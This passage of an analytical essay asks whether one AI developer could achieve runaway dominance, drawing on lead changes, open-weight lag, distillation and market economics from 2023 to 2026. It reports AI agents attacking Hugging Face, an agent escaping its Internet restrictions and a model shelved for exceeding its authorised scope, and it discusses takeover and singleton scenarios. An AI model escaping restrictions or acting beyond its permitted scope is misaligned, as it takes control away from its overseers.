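By this measure Anthropic was somewhat behind OpenBrain's schedule. The comparison could be wrong in either direction, because AI also speeds up work that people still lead, which would raise the true multiplier, while waiting to run experiments would lower it. In the table, going from 90 to 98 per cent automation makes research five times as fast, so a few jobs that only people can do would keep the multiplier far below OpenBrain's.

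The story's date for a superhuman programmer, March 2027, came partly from a trend METR had measured. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they would take a person, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Going from one hour to a working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the faster rate. That is too slow for AI to complete multi-year tasks by early 2027, so Kokotajlo and colleagues needed the trend to keep speeding up.

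A July 2025 revision of the AI 2027 forecast moved the median date back by a year and a half, though it kept 2027 as a serious possibility. The revision came before OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, so it may have been too cautious. A later date would affect the claim about a single power more than the claim about capability. If automation takes five years instead of one, OpenBrain's research may still become self-accelerating eventually, but its rivals will have had time to automate theirs.

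## The contest between AI developers from 2023 to 2026

The competition between real AI companies is evidence about whether one of them could pull ahead as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. OpenAI had the best model in 2023 and could use its revenue to build a better one, but it has since lost the lead several times and won it back. If scaling by itself concentrated capability in one developer, OpenAI should be far ahead of everyone else by now.

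### Changes of lead

GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median leading model held first place for about seven weeks.

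That count makes the contest look more open than it was, because it tracks models rather than companies. When GPT-5.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, it counted as a change of lead, although both models were OpenAI's. A company pulling far ahead of its rivals might also produce mostly changes of this kind. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI's models were in first place from August 2025 to June 2026 except for just over three weeks, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

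A runaway leader's margin would widen, but OpenAI's was often too small to measure. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place in Epoch's table from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. Another version of the table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0. Neither margin means much, because Epoch's range of uncertainty for each model is more than ten points wide. Epoch has since started publishing the chance that one model is better than another. In November, according to Bogaart and colleagues, it gave GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

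The lead kept changing through the autumn of 2026, and at the start of December OpenAI and Anthropic were level. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch first scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Anthropic took the overall lead on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2. About a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

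Other tests rank them differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first on a combined index, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. No developer can be very far ahead if the top model depends on which test is used.

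### How far behind the open-weight models are

Some developers publish their models' weights, the trained numbers inside the network, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. The strongest of these open-weight models now come mostly from China. If every leading company stopped selling its models, the rest of the world would still have the open ones.

Yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measures the lag as

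lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the date on which a closed model first reached the same score. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in mid-June 2026 and matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.4 dated from early March, so the lag was 3.4 months.

With Epoch AI's scores, the same formula instead gives a lag of seven months, because the first closed model at GLM-5.2's level was Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. Given the uncertainty in GLM-5.2's score, the lag could be anywhere from about two months to about ten. An average over many models is more reliable than a figure for one model, and Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with its earlier figure of three.

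| Ability | When | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability at GPT-4's level | 2023 to 2024 | More than a year |
| Reasoning at length before answering | September 2024 to January 2025 | Four months |
| Overall score on Epoch's index | Since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| Understanding furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About seven months |
| Hacking and computer security | October 2026 | Six to seven months |

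The first two rows come from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares Meta's Llama 3 with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1-preview. The last two come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and suggest that the lag in particular skills is longer than the overall average. Well-known tests may also understate how far followers lag, because developers can prepare for them.

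Epoch also measures the gap between open and closed models in points. The average gap is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the recent pace of about 17 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take between five and six months. That is longer than the average lag, perhaps because the lag is measured against an older closed model, and a much better one may have come out since.

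METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, so if a developer had a four-month lead, its AI could complete tasks about twice as long as its rivals' could. That advantage would be very valuable to a software company, but it would not let anyone disarm a rival.

A developer that trails the leader can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users. The model inferred the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. This supports Wu's view that a leader would struggle to dominate rivals who can retaliate. It is also what worries Naam's critics, since a small criminal group can run GLM 5.3 as easily as a government can.

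### How followers catch up

Many of the methods behind the leading models are public, and rivals can learn something even from those that aren't. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1-preview to reason, but rivals could see that such training worked. Within four months DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, and it published both the method and the weights. Large companies also use other developers' weights. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #190*, Microsoft built Microsoft-Decision-1 on a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

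Employees who change companies take unpublished methods with them. Dario Amodei worked on the 2020 scaling laws at OpenAI, then left to co-found Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI for first place. California, where both companies have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a rival. Some information spreads by less lawful means. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI caught an employee planting a listening device.

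A follower can also learn from the leader's product. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The weaker model doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error, as the strong one did. The leading companies forbid this in their terms of use but have trouble stopping it, because a question sent for training can look like any other. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2.

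Training a model to a given level also takes less computing over time. By Epoch's rough estimates, GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure Epoch labels speculative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released eight and a half months later, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ and scored almost exactly the same. So a follower reached GPT-5's level with about a seventh of the computing. Better algorithms and distillation could both have contributed, but Epoch's table doesn't show how much each did.

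The price of running a model falls in the same way. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, did about as well in November as GPT-6 Astra had in September, at roughly 15 per cent of the cost per task. Stewart (2026), in the October *Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

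Distillation may not stop a single developer from pulling ahead, because rivals can only imitate answers they can get, and a company can keep its best model to itself. Imitation also only helps a follower approach capabilities the leader has already surpassed. To overtake the leader, a follower needs its own research, and the companies that have traded first place all have large research staffs.

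### What favours the leaders

Computing power is the most unevenly distributed resource. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The amount added each quarter doubles about every nine months. Export controls widen the gap, though smuggling offsets this slightly. Trade data cited by Stewart suggest that about $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia.

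The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, so Chinese developers should be much more than a few months behind if computing power decided everything. The sevenfold figure somewhat overstates the American advantage, because American companies split their computers among several competing developers and use many of them to serve customers. Even so, the American lead so far is fairly short for such a large difference in computing power.

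Capital spending is large but spread over several firms. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Google and Meta build their own leading models. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both backed Anthropic. None of the four would want a single developer to become the only customer for its computers or the only supplier of models to its own business.

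Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to be about the same size by revenue, though they may count it differently. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI at nearly the same level in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026).

Open models threaten some of that income. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, can do many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic built its sales. Customers have little reason to pay a leader's prices for jobs that an open model does well enough, so the leaders' income depends on jobs where being a few months ahead matters.

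### Few firms or one

Economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra analyse this market in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). A developer pays for research and training before it has a single customer, and these costs are the same whether it then serves a thousand people or a billion. If F is the fixed cost, Q the number of jobs the model does and c the cost of running it for one job, the average cost of a job is

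F/Q + c

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, saw a tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models because of economies of scale. Suppose staying at the frontier costs $10 billion a year and running the model costs $1 a job. A company that does 5 billion jobs a year breaks even at $3 a job, and one that does 20 billion breaks even at $1.50. The bigger company can undercut the smaller one, win its customers and then lower its price further.

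Economies of scale can leave more than one company in a market if the market is large enough. Suppose customers together pay $60 billion a year more than their jobs cost to run. That is enough to support six companies with fixed costs of $10 billion each. If the cost of staying at the frontier rises to $40 billion per company while the surplus only doubles, it can support three. The market for large passenger aircraft has worked this way for decades, with two main manufacturers and very few successful newcomers.

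More than one developer can stay in the market because customers want different things. If two models were identical, a price war would push the price down towards the cost of running them, and neither developer could recover its fixed costs. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are good at different jobs, and many companies use both.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) makes a stronger case for monopoly. In its model, customers' use of an AI produces data that improve it, and the improvement attracts more customers. The industry tends towards one firm when the ratio η/μ_D exceeds a critical value. Here η is how strongly the data improve the product, and μ_D is how quickly the data lose their value. Early developers had a low η because they used public datasets, but the paper argues that human feedback and machine-made training data have raised it.

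The record since 2023 is hard to reconcile with this model. Developers were already training on human feedback when ChatGPT appeared, and the lead has changed many times since. One explanation is that the data age quickly, since customers' conversations with last year's system do little to improve this year's. Distillation also lets rivals benefit from the leader's data. The model could still turn out right if AI agents begin to learn on the job, since a company's own records would be much harder to copy. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI both makes it easier for new firms to start and rewards the largest ones.

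Even a monopoly would fall far short of a singleton, because a monopolist can raise its prices but still pays taxes and obeys courts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the industry's supply chain, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration does not reliably measure even market power, since an efficient firm can win a large share while competition stays strong.

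The American government has shown how much influence it has over a company that does hold a chokepoint. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use. When President Trump pushed late in 2026 to restore Jensen Huang as its chief executive, The Week's *Evening Review* (2026) called this an extraordinary intervention in a corporation. No developer has gained comparable influence over the government by coming first on an index. The two leading models also still fall short of Epoch's standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

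### Models the public never sees

Public scores leave out unreleased models. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether it would have beaten Fable 5.2. If it would have, Anthropic held the top position alone for a week in November partly because OpenAI had shelved Astra.

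Anthropic has unreleased models too. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system used one of them to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open for 18 years, and that it had the proof by the third day. This shows that a laboratory's best model can do valuable work before it has a public score, though one proof doesn't measure general capability.

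A company could be months further ahead than any index shows, depending on how long it waits before releasing a model. So far competition has kept the wait fairly short. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, it said that paying ChatGPT users would have the model within days.

### The pauses of 2026 and the White House accord

Bostrom's argument assumes that a leader will press its advantage, but in 2026 leaders sometimes held back. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking skills, according to its post *Improving our alignment and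 security efforts* (2026). In September an agent in training at OpenAI got past its Internet restrictions. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, quotes the company's promise to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models.

These decisions delayed the companies, but they are weak evidence that a leader would give up a chance at dominance. Each followed a failure of control, which a company that wanted to rule the world would also have had good reason to fix, because a model that exceeds its owner's limits is of little use for carrying out its owner's plans. OpenAI also lost little by stopping. Anthropic passed it on Epoch's index, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's score about a week later.

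A developer that paused would fall further behind if progress were faster, and companies already think about who might pass them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Close competition reduces the chance of a single winner, but under a policy like this it also makes developers less likely to pause.

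The companies have looked for ways to slow down together. In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories and for coordination on the pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since agreed to admit such evaluators in some form, and that Amodei has written a second essay listing what legislation should contain. He also reports that OpenAI proposed that laboratories publish their pretraining loss and use it to set a common pace. These figures would help rivals check on one another, but they leave out reinforcement learning, which produced most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025.

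On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump had said days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the accord hardly tests whether a government could restrain a leading developer. It also leaves out the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. The push over Nvidia's chief executive is better evidence of what the government could do if it wanted to, but in that case the government was trying to help the industry.

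### When AI does most of the research

People did most AI research from 2023 to 2026, and the same gaps between developers could matter far more once AI does it. If capability doubled every two weeks, for example, a four-month lead would make the leader about 400 times as capable as its followers. Faster research would shorten the lag only if followers could copy faster too. Some of what they need, such as new data centres and chips, would still take months or years to arrive.

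Leading developers might also stop selling their best models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell them now because they need money for computing power and because a rival would take any customers they turned away. If a model earned its owner more by doing research than by serving customers, the owner could keep it private, and followers could not distill it when they most needed to. Owners would have a further incentive to withhold models because chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research.

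No single dominant superintelligent power has emerged yet. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI sells access to it for $20 a month.
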